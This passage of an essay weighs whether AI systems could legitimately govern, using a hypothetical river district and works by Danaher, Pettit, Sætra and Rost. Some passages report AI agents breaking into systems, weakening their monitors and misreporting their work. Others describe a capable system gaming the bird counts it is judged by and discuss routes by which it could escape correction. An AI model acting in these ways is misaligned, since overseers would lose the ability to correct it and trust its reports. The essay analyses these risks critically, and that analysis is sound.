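w × (an equal share of R) + (1 − w) × (a share of R in proportion to what the player returned last round), where w = (R/200)²².

When the pool holds 180 units, w is about 0.1, and a player who made half of last round's returns gets about 86 units. When the pool is full, w is 1 and the same player gets 50, like everyone else. In a second experiment, this rule did as well as the AI and produced less inequality. A retrained AI later earned the players somewhat more in total, again with more inequality. But the players said the simple rule was fairer and easier to understand, and they would rather play under it again.

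Players may have preferred the simple rule partly because it was explained to them. Koster and colleagues told the groups with the simple rule how it worked, but told those with the AI only that the manager aimed to earn players as much as possible. Either way, the result weakens the case for guardianship, because players got most of the benefit of the AI's judgment from the simple rule. A council could write such a rule into its bylaws and amend it later.

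In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues had an AI recommend which members of a group should be connected to one another. By the end, people cooperated 77.7 per cent of the time, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups with fixed connections. The AI moved people who refused to cooperate into small clusters of cooperative neighbours, rather than isolating them as earlier methods had.

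None of these experiments compared a machine with democratic decision-making. In the pool game, players could not talk to one another, agree on a rule or vote, although the economist Elinor Ostrom showed that real communities often preserve fisheries and irrigation systems by doing so. Simulations allow larger tests, but with artificial citizens. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which an AI set taxes for simulated workers. The AI arrived at a formula that economists already knew, while the workers learned to avoid tax by moving income from one year to the next. The review notes that such results are only as reliable as the simulation's model of people.

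### Choices among values

Pournaras and colleagues, as noted earlier, found no established science that tells a government which goal to pursue. A language model will still choose one if asked. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (April 2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. Each model answered six times for each country. On average, they gave pensions 15.3 per cent in Spain and 14.1 per cent in Germany, whereas pensions and services for older people take 40 to 45 per cent of European social spending. They gave housing about four times its real share. The two models with the most similar budgets were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese, so the models did not divide along national lines.

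The comparison exaggerates how unusual the models' allocations were. The twelve areas included education, justice and the environment, most of which lies outside the usual statistics on social spending, so the other shares had to be smaller. The instructions for Spain also mentioned a housing crisis. More importantly, differing from an existing budget does not make the models wrong. Someone who favours machine rule could say that the models had identified how much Europe spends on the old at the expense of the young. A pensioner could call the same result a bias, and no later measurement would show which of them was right. The study does show that models from four companies can have similar spending priorities without any public body having decided that they should.

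Models disagree on other moral questions. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports a test of four models on cases in which one person dies so that five can live. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever that sends a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. When saving the five meant pushing someone off a bridge or giving up a patient who would otherwise survive, Claude mostly refused and the other three mostly agreed. The researchers then told the models to reason by different moral principles. Gemini complied, Mistral partly complied, Llama barely changed, and Claude was hard to persuade that consequences alone could justify the choice. A legislature that adopted one of these models would also adopt its moral position, which might be hard to change.

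A defender of guardianship can answer that a much more capable system would settle such disputes by reasoning better than any person. The political scientist Sean Ingham has pointed out how far people who disagree with the system would have to change their minds. If a resident is 90 per cent sure that the farms deserve priority, and a procedure known to be right 99 per cent of the time gives the opposite answer, the laws of probability require the resident's confidence to fall to about 8 per cent. Few people would revise a moral view that much, and they would not be irrational, because they would first need evidence for the 99 per cent figure, and there is no way to measure how often a procedure answers moral questions correctly.

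### What a crowd knows

Critics of democracy often compare an expert with a single voter, but a group can be right more often than any of its members. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved this for yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. Suppose that 101 residents vote on whether the district's aquifer can supply another year of pumping, and that each has a 55 per cent chance of being right. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are, so its chance of being right is

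P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to k = 101, which comes to about 0.84.

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. With 1,001 voters, the chance that the majority is right rises above 99.9 per cent. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

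The result depends on voters making their mistakes independently. Suppose some of the 101 residents stop judging for themselves and vote as an AI model recommends. The model is right 80 per cent of the time, far more often than any of them:

| Residents who follow the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 11 | 87% |
| 21 | 81% |
| 41 | 80% |
| 101 | 80% |

A few followers improve the outcome because they add good information to the vote. Once 41 people follow the model, however, the other 60 can almost never outvote that bloc when the model is wrong. The district as a whole then judges slightly worse than before, even though each follower judges better. It also loses a warning sign, because when independent voters get a question wrong, the result is usually close, which gives the council a reason to look again. If everyone follows the model, the vote is unanimous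 whether the model is right or wrong.

The calculation shows that a machine has to be better than the group, not just better than its average member. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time would still beat the independent voters. Real voters are also far from independent, since they read the same newspapers and follow the same parties, so 84 per cent overstates their collective accuracy.

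In *Democratic Reason* (2013), the political theorist Hélène Landemore gives a different reason to trust large groups. She builds on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page about people solving a hard problem together. The best individual problem-solvers tend to think alike, so they get stuck at the same point. A more varied group can continue because someone in it sees an improvement the others missed. In the river district, three leading hydrologists might all recommend deeper cuts to the farms' water, while a retired ditch-keeper might know that an old canal loses a tenth of its water through a crack. Landemore concludes that including everyone is the simplest way to get such variety when nobody knows in advance whose knowledge will matter.

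The theorem assumes that people recognise a better solution when someone points it out. That is reasonable for fixing a leaking canal, but much less so for choosing between farms and wetland. A machine that has learned from the writing of millions of people might also contain more perspectives than any council. But the ditch-keeper may never have written down what he knows, and four models produced similar budgets, which suggests that consulting several machines does not guarantee variety.

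In *The Power of the Multitude*, Bagg finds the democrats who rely on formal results less convincing than their critics. Bagg instead defends democracy on the ground that competitive elections and universal suffrage make it harder for a small group to capture the state and use it for itself. This defense does not claim that ordinary voters judge well. If preventing capture is the main benefit of voting, a machine that gives better answers does not make voting unnecessary, because someone could capture the machine.

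### Whether the machine would serve everyone

Dahl argued that governing takes not only knowledge but also "a firm resistance to all the enormous temptations of power", and he expected any guardians to abuse their position within a few years or a few generations. An AI seems to escape this objection because it has no relatives to appoint and no use for personal wealth. Sætra (2020) argues in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* that if power corrupts, a machine's lack of a corruptible nature is an advantage.

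But greed is only one reason a ruler might fail the public. The AI that neglected the rich player in the redistribution game had no private interests. It harmed the group because its training had given it an inaccurate model of how people behave. And even if a guardian has no private interests, the company that trains it does, and so does a government that controls the company.

The conduct of AI agents in 2026 gives little reason for that much trust. That year, AI developers and government testers reported agents that broke into computer systems without permission, weakened the software that monitored them and gave false accounts of what they had done. Some of this may have been excessive persistence with an assigned task rather than anything like ambition. The difference would matter little to people living under a guardian, since a system could dry out the wetland just by pursuing a crop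 target too hard.

Defenders of machine rule can reply that developers can put an AI through thousands of simulated crises before it takes office, which nobody can do with a candidate for mayor. This is a real advantage, but a limited one. If a system makes 1,000 test decisions without a serious betrayal, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of betrayal is below about 0.3 per cent. A system that made one decision a week for twenty years would make 1,040 decisions, so a clean test record would still be compatible with about three betrayals in that time. The calculation also assumes that the system would behave the same way in office as it did in the tests, when people could still switch it off.

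Democracies also fail some of their people, and a fair comparison has to include those failures. Dahl cites John Stuart Mill's observation in 1861 that Parliament hardly ever looked at a question from a working man's point of view, because working men had no vote. Majorities can also exploit a minority that has full voting rights. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes such a case among three language-model agents, who elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. A supporter of guardianship could use this against majority rule, but the planners who exploited the third agent were themselves AI systems, so it is at least as good an argument against giving AI systems power.

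Dahl also asked how a guardianship would begin and end. Someone has to choose the first guardians and their successors, and remove them if they turn out badly. If the guardian were an AI, its successor could be the next version of the model, and the company that released it would be choosing the next government. Shaveko's *The democracy and substantive justice* rejects Dahl's case for democracy, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of. That may be true, but someone must still select the guardians. If the public is competent to recognise a good guardian, it is also competent to judge a good deal else about government. Otherwise, someone else must choose on the public's behalf and needs a right to do so.

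### From expert to ruler

A machine could be wise and loyal and still lack authority, unless those qualities are enough to confer it. Supporters of guardianship often compare government to medicine or flying, where sensible people let experts decide. Dahl answers that a patient can refuse treatment, whereas a state can imprison people who disobey it.

The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that people have a right not to live under the decisions of an incompetent body. A defendant can object to a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens can likewise object to an electorate that knows almost nothing about what it is deciding. He therefore favours experiments with epistocracy, in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. For example, voters might have to pass an exam, or the state might estimate statistically how the public would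 vote if well informed, and adopt that result.

This argument only disqualifies incompetent rulers. Brennan accepts that superior knowledge does not by itself give anyone authority. A judge may dismiss a drunken jury, but that doesn't entitle the most intelligent person in the courthouse to decide the case. Similarly, Brennan's principle could justify keeping an ignorant council from controlling the sluices, but putting a machine in charge of them would need a separate argument.

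In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued for a "service conception" of authority, on which authority exists to help people do what they already have reason to do. A farmer, for example, has good reason to keep the aquifer from running dry. If the farmer would do this better by obeying a pumping schedule than by deciding alone how much to pump, the body that sets the schedule normally has authority over the farmer's pumping. The farmer should then treat the schedule as settling the matter, rather than as one more opinion to weigh.

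A machine could meet this condition, so Raz's theory is probably the strongest support for the fourth premise. But the theory would give the machine authority only on subjects where following it helps, and that authority can vary from person to person. A hydrologist who knows the aquifer better than the machine may have no duty to follow it. Raz also excluded matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, such as choosing whom to marry. Whether a valley should give up farming may be a collective matter of this kind, and if so, a better answer from outside would not give anyone the right to impose it.

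In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund argues that being right about what others should do doesn't make someone their boss. He calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. He also holds that public reason requires a justification for political power to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He thinks no expert can meet this requirement, because reasonable people will always dispute who the experts are. Mulligan replies that reasonable people also object to democracy, and that a test that rules out every form of government cannot count against any particular one.

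Estlund's best answer is that democracy does not rank citizens, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to place some people above others. That works well against rule by graduates but less well against an AI, which would stand above all citizens equally, at least if its owners had no special influence over it. In another paper, Estlund calls the hope that democracy could save people from rule against their will a "Holy Grail" that nobody seems to have found. The farmers who lose the council vote live under a decision they opposed, much as they would under a guardian, though they can campaign to reverse it.

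Some evidence suggests that people value a vote mainly for what it gets them. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money and paid 30 per cent of it in tax to organisations from a list of ten. They could pay for a say in choosing the recipient, which was otherwise picked at random, and they paid more when their influence was greater. Most of them believed, correctly, that other participants would choose recipients they found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted a say as a means to a good result. If so, people might give up their say to a machine that reliably delivered that result. But the experiment measured what people would pay for a say, and they may have a right to one even if they would give it up for little money.

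### Sætra's magical decision box

Henrik Skaug Sætra's defence of AI rule avoids many of these objections by leaving the choice of goals to people. Sætra argues that politics should first establish a society's fundamental values, and that the society should then carry out the policies that best serve them. AI may one day be better than people at finding such policies, and if so, Sætra argues, people should let it choose and carry them out. Sætra did not think the AI of 2020 was good enough, and says the argument is void if AI never becomes good enough.

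To separate the political question from the technical one, Sætra imagines a society that finds a magical decision box. People enter goals and constraints, and the box returns policies. In rigorous tests it beats human experts and makes no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra asks whether the society should use it and considers possible objections from political theory.

One objection is that people need to take part in politics to live well. Sætra replies that few people take much part now, and that they might participate more if politics were about basic values instead of the details of tax law. Another objection is that a government without participation lacks legitimacy. Sætra answers that everyone would be equally free to debate the goals and equally excluded from making policy, which is more equality than existing democracies offer. To the objection that machines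 cannot make moral decisions, Sætra replies that they already help to decide who gets bail and that we hold people responsible for the results. Sætra accepts the system only with means of control, a backup and public participation, so it would hold a mandate rather than the unlimited power of a guardian.

Goals are hard to separate from policies. The river district could tell the box to protect households, farms and the wetland, and everyone would agree. But the box cannot use that instruction until someone decides how many farms may go bankrupt to save the wetland. The council could settle such trade-offs in advance for every case that might arise, but it would then have made most of the political decisions itself. Otherwise the box has to settle them, and because nobody understands its reasoning, nobody can tell which values it used. Sætra acknowledges that technical issues are also political.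 A workable version would probably have the box return several plans, with the drawbacks of each, and let the council choose, which would make the box close to an adviser.

### What a people would lose

According to a University of Oslo page on Sætra's work, if human involvement in politics is important, its supporters may need new and stronger defences. Donahue (2025) tries to supply one in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*. Donahue supposes that an AI makes correct decisions more often than any person or group, and argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by such an AI. One of these objections is that well-informed voters come disproportionately from privileged groups and may share their biases. Gibbons, in *Are there demographic objections to democracy*, argues that this reasoning would also count against democracy. Rule by an AI gives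 no group of citizens extra votes, although some groups may have written far more of its training text than others.

Donahue's own objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people enough opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. The objection concerns the people as a whole, because individuals could still be brave or generous in private life under any government. If one country abolishes slavery after decades of argument, and a machine abolishes it immediately in another, both have the same law, but only the first country's citizens came to see the wrong and put it right. On this view, good results cannot replace the value of that collective record.

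The obvious objection is that the freedom of the people who would have been enslaved during those decades matters more than their country's chance to improve itself, and that it would be callous to ask them to wait. Donahue's argument is therefore weakest where a democracy is doing grave harm that a machine could end. It is stronger where the stakes are lower or the right answer is in dispute. It also requires adequate opportunity for moral achievement, which a people can have without making every decision itself. The river district can let a machine set the sluices each week without losing such an achievement, but it would lose one if a machine decided whether the wetland should survive, even if it chose well.

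## Reasons citizens can follow and power they can take back

Suppose a river district puts an AI system in charge of its water, and the system makes good decisions in the district's interest. One April it closes the sluices to the eastern farms for the whole season, and their harvest fails. When the farmers ask why, they receive a model with 40,000 interacting variables that no hydrologist can follow. Nobody has the authority or the means to reopen the sluices. The decision may well have been right, but the farmers can still object that they cannot assess the reasons for it, and that neither they nor anyone answerable to them could have stopped it.

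The complaint about reasons is part of the debate over public reason, the requirement that those who hold political power justify it with reasons all citizens can assess. The complaint about control is part of the debate over non-domination, which requires that no one have uncontrolled power to interfere with others, even if they never use it. An AI system could meet either condition and fail the other, since it might explain every order clearly but be impossible to remove, or make baffling decisions but be easy to switch off.

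Public reason does not require agreement. A farmer may care less about the wetland than the council does but still recognise "the wetland dries out below 14 million" as a reason, check it against the survey, and argue that the survey is out of date.

### Danaher's argument against algocracy

Algocracy is government in which algorithms structure or make public decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher uses the word neutrally, and it can describe routine administration. For example, a tax office is partly algocratic if software selects which returns its inspectors see.

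People often object that such systems collect data about them in secret. Danaher sets that privacy problem aside and asks whether people can understand how the systems reach their results. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems leaves people less room to do either.
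3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on a mixed view of legitimacy, in which both results and procedures count. If only results counted, Danaher argues, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. Danaher also sets a fairly high standard of comprehension. Taxpayers must be able to scrutinise the factors the software uses, rather than just know that it looks for likely tax evaders. They need not follow every line of code, but an explanation that only trained specialists can follow would not be enough.

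To support the second premise, Danaher describes an Amazon warehouse. Warehouses traditionally stored similar items together, such as books with books. Amazon's "chaotic storage" algorithm instead puts each item wherever there is space. Workers understand that the purpose is efficiency, but they need the algorithm to plot their route to each item. Danaher expects public decisions to become similarly hard to follow. Companies and governments keep their algorithms secret, and systems that learn from data often produce results that their own programmers cannot explain. Each new program is also built on many others, so tracing a single result through all of them would take an enormous amount of work.

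The second premise describes a tendency that a government can resist. In the pool-sharing experiment, for example, a simple written rule kept most of the AI's advantage, and players could see how it worked. The first premise is more open to doubt, because existing democracies might not meet its standard either. Few citizens can scrutinise how a central bank sets interest rates, so they rely on opposition parties, journalists and outside economists to do it for them. A more defensible premise would require reasons that critics independent of the government can check on citizens' behalf. That is a lower standard than Danaher's, but an overseer whose reasoning no expert can follow would still fail it.

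Danaher does not conclude that governments should get rid of algorithms. Algorithms can find tax evaders whom understaffed offices miss, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. Governments need to weigh these benefits against the loss of comprehension, which Danaher doubts any single remedy, including human review, would remove.

### Volkov's reply

Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks this argument oversimplifies. On Volkov's account, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the government's obligations and the public's rights. Algorithms do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense, so standards developed for human rulers apply to them with less force. For example, a water commissioner who refuses to explain a cut to farmers breaks a duty to them, but a program that cannot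 explain the cut does not. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need a new basis for calling it illegitimate, not that it is legitimate.

This reply is weakest when people are still responsible for the machine's decisions. If the council adopts a program's recommended cut, it owes the farmers an explanation, and it cannot escape that duty by choosing an adviser that has none. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also puts the burden on the authority behind a decision. It argues that the decision fails a basic test of democratic legitimacy if that authority cannot connect the outcome to the relevant facts and rules in a way that affected people can understand. Volkov's reply is much stronger when a guardian rules, because after ten years there may be no official left who owes anybody an explanation. Residents could blame whoever installed the guardian, but that would not give them a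 claim against the guardian itself.

Authorisation might supply the new basis that Volkov asks for. In *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, Joe Slater (2025) imagines an AI called Landru that drafts laws using data on what the whole population wants. The drafts are so good that politicians start to adopt them unchanged. After one politician departs from Landru's advice with bad results, a referendum lets the AI legislate directly. Its laws follow public opinion and work well, but Slater argues that a community must also authorise its important decisions, which it cannot do unless someone can explain them to it. He compares the public to an employer whose assistant orders new furniture without asking. The employer can object even if they would have ordered the same furniture the next day.

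The referendum complicates the example, because the public did authorise Landru once. Slater grants that an assistant with general permission to decide does the employer no wrong, but thinks the employer may still feel left out of the decision. This seems more serious if the employer cannot withdraw the permission. An employer who can withdraw it at any time remains in charge, unlike an electorate that voted once, a generation ago, and has no way to vote again.

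### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Danaher uses "opacity" for anything that human reason cannot penetrate. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, divides this into two problems. Reasoning is opaque if we lack the tools to see it, and incomprehensible if we could see all of it and still not follow it. Better tools for looking inside a model may cure opacity, but they cannot cure incomprehensibility. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds a legal cause, which is that owners deliberately withhold information about their systems. The remedy depends on the cause:

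| Why nobody can follow the decision | Example in the river district | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The owner keeps the system secret | The supplier will not release the formula that ranks farms | A law or contract that requires disclosure |
| Nobody has the tools to see the reasoning | The council owns the model but cannot tell which data led to a cut | Better tools for inspecting models, or a simpler model |
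| People can see the reasoning but cannot follow it | The council has a complete record that no team of hydrologists can understand | Use the system only where people can check its results |

Secrecy is in principle the easiest of these to fix, but the people who would have to end it often benefit from it. Officials and companies say that the public would exploit a published rule, or that competitors would copy it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that these concerns can also be used to hide bias, inefficiency or neglect. It finds that secrecy is justified much less often than people assume, because regulators can require different disclosures to different audiences. The river district, for instance, could publish the main factors in its rule and show the exact thresholds only to auditors.

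Disclosure may still leave residents with little control. In *Beyond Transparency*, Zeynep Pamuk argues that transparency and a popular alternative, the counterfactual explanation, promise to empower individuals but create new forms of dependence. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed their result. For example, a farmer might learn that the farm would have kept its water if its canals had been lined with concrete. The farmer would then know how to satisfy the system, but not who chose that test or whether it is sensible. Pamuk prefers explanations that help the public scrutinise power.

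Rost considers incomprehensibility the only structural failure of legitimacy. He expects it wherever a machine governs better because it can think in ways that people cannot, since forcing it to reason in human terms would give up that advantage. But people can sometimes check a decision without following how the system found it. A judge may reach a verdict on a hunch, but the written opinion still has to support it. Nobody needs to follow the search that produced a water plan to see that it supplies the hospital, leaves 14 million for the wetland and cuts no farm's water by more than a third. A computer can likewise check a proof regardless of how it was found.

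This answer fails when the justification depends on something people cannot check. The machine might forecast that the aquifer will be lost in thirty years unless the eastern farms close now. The farmers would have to take the forecast on trust, and the order to close the farms would not meet the standard of public reason even if the forecast was accurate.

People could instead rely on the machine's track record, as Raz's theory of authority allows. Rost finds this the most promising route to legitimacy, but warns that a much more capable system could influence the measures people judge it by. For example, if the district judged its machine by counts of marsh birds, the machine could raise the counts by sending water to the three ponds where people count them.

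### The kindly master

An AI system that explained itself perfectly might still be impossible to control. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) illustrates the problem with an example that dates back to ancient Rome, a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, so the slave can do as he likes each day. The slave is still unfree, because this depends on permission that the master could withdraw at any time. Pettit also compares the master to a doorkeeper, who has standby control over everyone who walks through the doors because he can shut them at will, even if they are all open now.

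Domination, in this sense, is the power to interfere more or less at will in another person's choices, whether by removing an option, penalizing it or deceiving the person about it. Someone with this power dominates others even if they are unlikely to use it or would rather not have it. Being treated well therefore does not show that people are free, because they might owe that treatment to a kind master rather than to effective laws.

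In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit reserves his serious complaint about this kind of power for threats to the basic liberties, which include speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He also distinguishes a power that someone has now from one they might acquire. If the river district's machine only gives advice, it has no power over the sluices. The council might one day connect it to them, and how much that should worry the farmers depends on how likely it is. A machine that already runs the sluices has power over the farmers now, however gently it uses that power. A machine that is officially only an adviser would arguably have the same power if it could break into the sluice controls at will.

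### A ruler with no interests of its own

Sætra saw a machine's lack of corruptible motives as an advantage. But the objection to a kindly master does not depend on his being selfish, because a master who sincerely put the slave's good first would still be a master. A more promising defence of the machine is that domination means dependence on someone else's will, and a machine has no will.

Pettit's definition of an agent makes this defence difficult. He counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He applies the definition to councils and teams, but it would also fit an AI that ran the sluices to meet a crop target in wet and dry years. Pettit adds that agents must be aware of their power to dominate others. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could be aware of anything, but if the system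 lists "close sluice 4" among its options when it plans, it has the kind of awareness that matters to the farmer downstream.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit is answering, offers a better defence of the machine. Kolodny thinks the main wrong in slavery and caste is subordination, or ranking below another person. He thinks an artificial or collective body can dominate people, but that it makes no sense to rank a person below one. People governed by a machine would therefore avoid one of the worst features of servitude, if no human controlled it. Kolodny also observes that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", and this may be just as true of a machine. If its developer or operator could steer it, residents would be subject to those people, who would be harder to identify than a minister.

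A machine might also escape the objection if it had no discretion. Pettit contrasts groups that make plans for whatever comes up with teams that only carry out prepared plans, such as lifeguards with drills for rip currents and cramp. A program that applies the council's published formula for sharing water is like the lifeguards. It cannot decide to punish a farmer who criticised it, so the farmer does not depend on its goodwill. But Pettit notes that even lifeguards would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. So even a simple program needs narrow limits on its authority, and people need some control over whoever can rewrite its formula.

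Under Pettit's "tough-luck test", people who live under a decision they opposed are not dominated if they have good reason to see it as bad luck under a system that everyone controls equally, and not as the work of a hostile or indifferent will. An impartial machine could meet part of this test, because the eastern farmers might know that it was not biased against them. But unlike farmers who lose a council vote, they would have no share of control over the machine, and could only hope that it stayed impartial after its next update.

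These arguments are compatible with giving machines some power. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Seth Lazar (2024) argues that algorithmic power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by those with the authority to use it. These conditions are hard to maintain when the system is far more capable than the people who are supposed to enforce them.

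### Rost's six conditions

Rost sets six conditions for any proposal to give an AI system a role in governing. He first applies each of them to an existing or historical institution, and then to a hypothetical superintelligent authority:

| Condition | What the proposal must show | Comparison | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Why its ability gives it authority and not just useful expertise | Algorithmic risk scores in sentencing | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
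| Accountability | That overseers can see what it does, make it answer and impose consequences | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | That people can correct it or shut it down | The Roman dictatorship | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | That the people it governs can effectively contest its decisions | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
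| Subsidiarity | That it acts only where lower levels of government cannot, and that its powers do not spread | The EU's "yellow card" | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | That government can continue if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

By "structural", Rost means that a failure comes from the gap in ability itself and would appear however anyone built the system. The authority in question is not a guardian. Rost calls it "bounded superintelligent authority" and defines it in five parts:

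1. An AI system far more capable than any person or institution, across many areas relevant to government, has a defined role.
2. A constitution confines its authority to one field, such as checking whether states comply with treaties.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything else.
4. The constitution gives people ways to constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
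5. The arrangement needs fresh authorisation at regular intervals.

Rost also assumes that the system is trying to carry out its mandate, which is revocable on paper. Even so, the system has structural failures on four of the six conditions. Rost considers legitimacy and non-domination the hardest, because existing theories do not explain what it would mean to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the reasoning, or to contest the decisions of something vastly more capable.

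Subsidiarity is the principle that the lowest level of government able to do a job effectively should do it. It supports giving a superintelligent system some tasks, since there may be problems that no human institution can handle. Limiting the system to those tasks is difficult, and Rost describes three ways its powers could spread. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the earlier ones well. The system might exceed its mandate in an emergency and win approval afterwards because its action worked. Or the limits of its mandate might be unclear. For example, a fair division of water depends on crop prices, which depend on farm subsidies. Voters might approve each step separately and still leave local institutions with little to decide.

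The European Union has a procedure for resisting this kind of expansion. If national parliaments holding at least a third of the allotted votes object to a draft law within eight weeks, they trigger a "yellow card", and the European Commission has to review the draft, though it may keep it unchanged. Twelve parliaments first used the procedure in 2012, against a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments in the Council, not because it accepted the parliaments' objection. Rost concludes that the card succeeded only because political conditions already favoured withdrawal. A procedure like this would be weaker still against an AI system that could show, each time, that it would do the job better.

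### Why the checks fail together

Central bankers know much more about monetary policy than most of the legislators who oversee them. The oversight works tolerably well because legislators can see whether inflation is near its target, ask their own economists to assess the bank's testimony, and appoint someone else when the governor's term ends. These checks are also largely independent. A bank that publishes little about its reasoning may still have to answer hard questions from a committee, and a governor who evades them can lose the job.

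Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability would disable all these checks at once, because each requires overseers who can judge the work for themselves. If they cannot, they learn nothing from published reasons, cannot recognise a bad answer, and do not know when to dismiss the system. Citizens who cannot judge the work also cannot assess the system's reasons or contest its decisions effectively, so legitimacy and non-domination fail along with accountability.

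The effect can be large. Suppose the river district has three checks on its machine, and each misses 20 per cent of serious errors. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the same error only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose the council has dismissed its hydrologist, and all three checks now rely on the machine's own reports, which omit 20 per cent of serious errors. Every check misses the errors that the reports omit, so the combined failure rate is at least 20 per cent, however many checks use those reports.

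The Roman dictatorship shows that taking power back depends on more than written limits. In an extreme emergency, Rome could give one person full authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, not to change it. In the classic example, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, such dictatorships succeeded because the dictator was not much more capable than other leading Romans, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered consequences if he had refused. The six-month limit did not stop Julius Caesar from becoming dictator for life in 44 BC.

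A superintelligent system might meet none of those conditions. Rost considers three ways in which it could remain correctable:

- It might value being corrected, but ensuring this is the alignment problem that researchers have yet to solve.
- Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a system that capable.
- It might be unable to escape, but this contradicts the assumption that it is far more capable than people.

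Rost adds a fourth possibility, that the system might decide for itself that accepting correction helps it govern well by preserving people's trust. This would be welcome, but people would be in the position of the kindly master's slave, able to correct the system only as long as it continued to think they should.

### Doubts about the framework

Rost considers the objection that his assumptions guarantee the result, because the six conditions come from democratic theory and the hypothetical system is by definition beyond human understanding. He replies that every institution would fail under a rigged framework, whereas human institutions get mixed results under his. This is a fair defense of the conditions, but his definition of "radical" raises a similar problem. He calls a gap in ability radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work,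 so the checks fail under a radical gap by definition.

It remains unclear when a real system would cross that line, since superior ability alone is not enough. A machine could plan a season's irrigation far better than any hydrologist, but the gap would not be radical in Rost's sense, because the council could still measure how much water reached the wetland. The gap might be radical if the same machine made a thirty-year forecast of the aquifer. The framework therefore works better for testing particular tasks than for judging a system as a whole. Rost comes close to this view when he suggests restricting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its results.

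Under the framework, failing any one condition is also enough to reject a proposal. Rost acknowledges that existing institutions do not fully meet all six, so the rule, taken literally, would also abolish many central banks and regulators. It also ignores how well the alternative performs. If the river district's council had let the wetland dry out twice, a machine with an imperfect appeals process might still be an improvement. A more reasonable rule would reject a proposal for a single failure only when that failure could make the others permanent. Corrigibility is the clearest case, because a council that cannot switch the system off may be unable to fix other failures, such as a weak appeals process, that it could otherwise repair later.

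Rost's definition includes only one AI system, and he says several systems checking one another might change the findings on resilience and non-domination. As with Alexander's Parliament of Angels, resilience would improve only if the systems did not share the same faults. The effect on non-domination is less certain, because on Pettit's account a group can also dominate people if each member knows the others would support it. Three systems that could agree to overrule the council would in practice be a single master. Several systems would help more if they could only block one another's orders and the council decided whenever they disagreed.

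### What a revocable mandate needs

The failures of Rost's hypothetical authority show what a council would have to arrange before it could withdraw a mandate in practice.

The mandate should exclude decisions that nobody could later undo. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents people from contesting it in future. It also holds that where fundamental rights, coercion or irreversible consequences are at stake, the chain of authorisation must end in a human decision-maker. In the river district, the system could still divide the farms' water and move some of it to the city in a heatwave, up to a limit set by the council. It could not cancel a farm's permit, shut off a farm for a whole season or reduce the wetland's guaranteed share. A court or an independent panel would decide whether a disputed order fell within those limits.

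The district can enforce part of the scope with hardware. If an engineer fits the wetland's sluice with a steel stop that keeps it from closing past the minimum flow, bad orders can't reduce the marsh's water below that level, even if nobody understands the program that sends them. Rost mentions such physical or structural limits as a possible substitute for being able to contest a superior system's decisions. They are much less suited to a system whose main power is to persuade people.

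The mandate should also expire unless the council votes to renew it, because if ending it required a vote, a divided or distracted council would keep the system by default. Late October would be a good expiry date, because the harvest would be over and the district would have five months to arrange an alternative before irrigation resumed. The council should vote separately on new tasks, so that it does not give the system control over permits just because the sluices ran well for a season. Rost recommends slowing this gradual transfer of tasks with constitutional limits that are hard to change, and having the authorities write rules for emergencies in advance.

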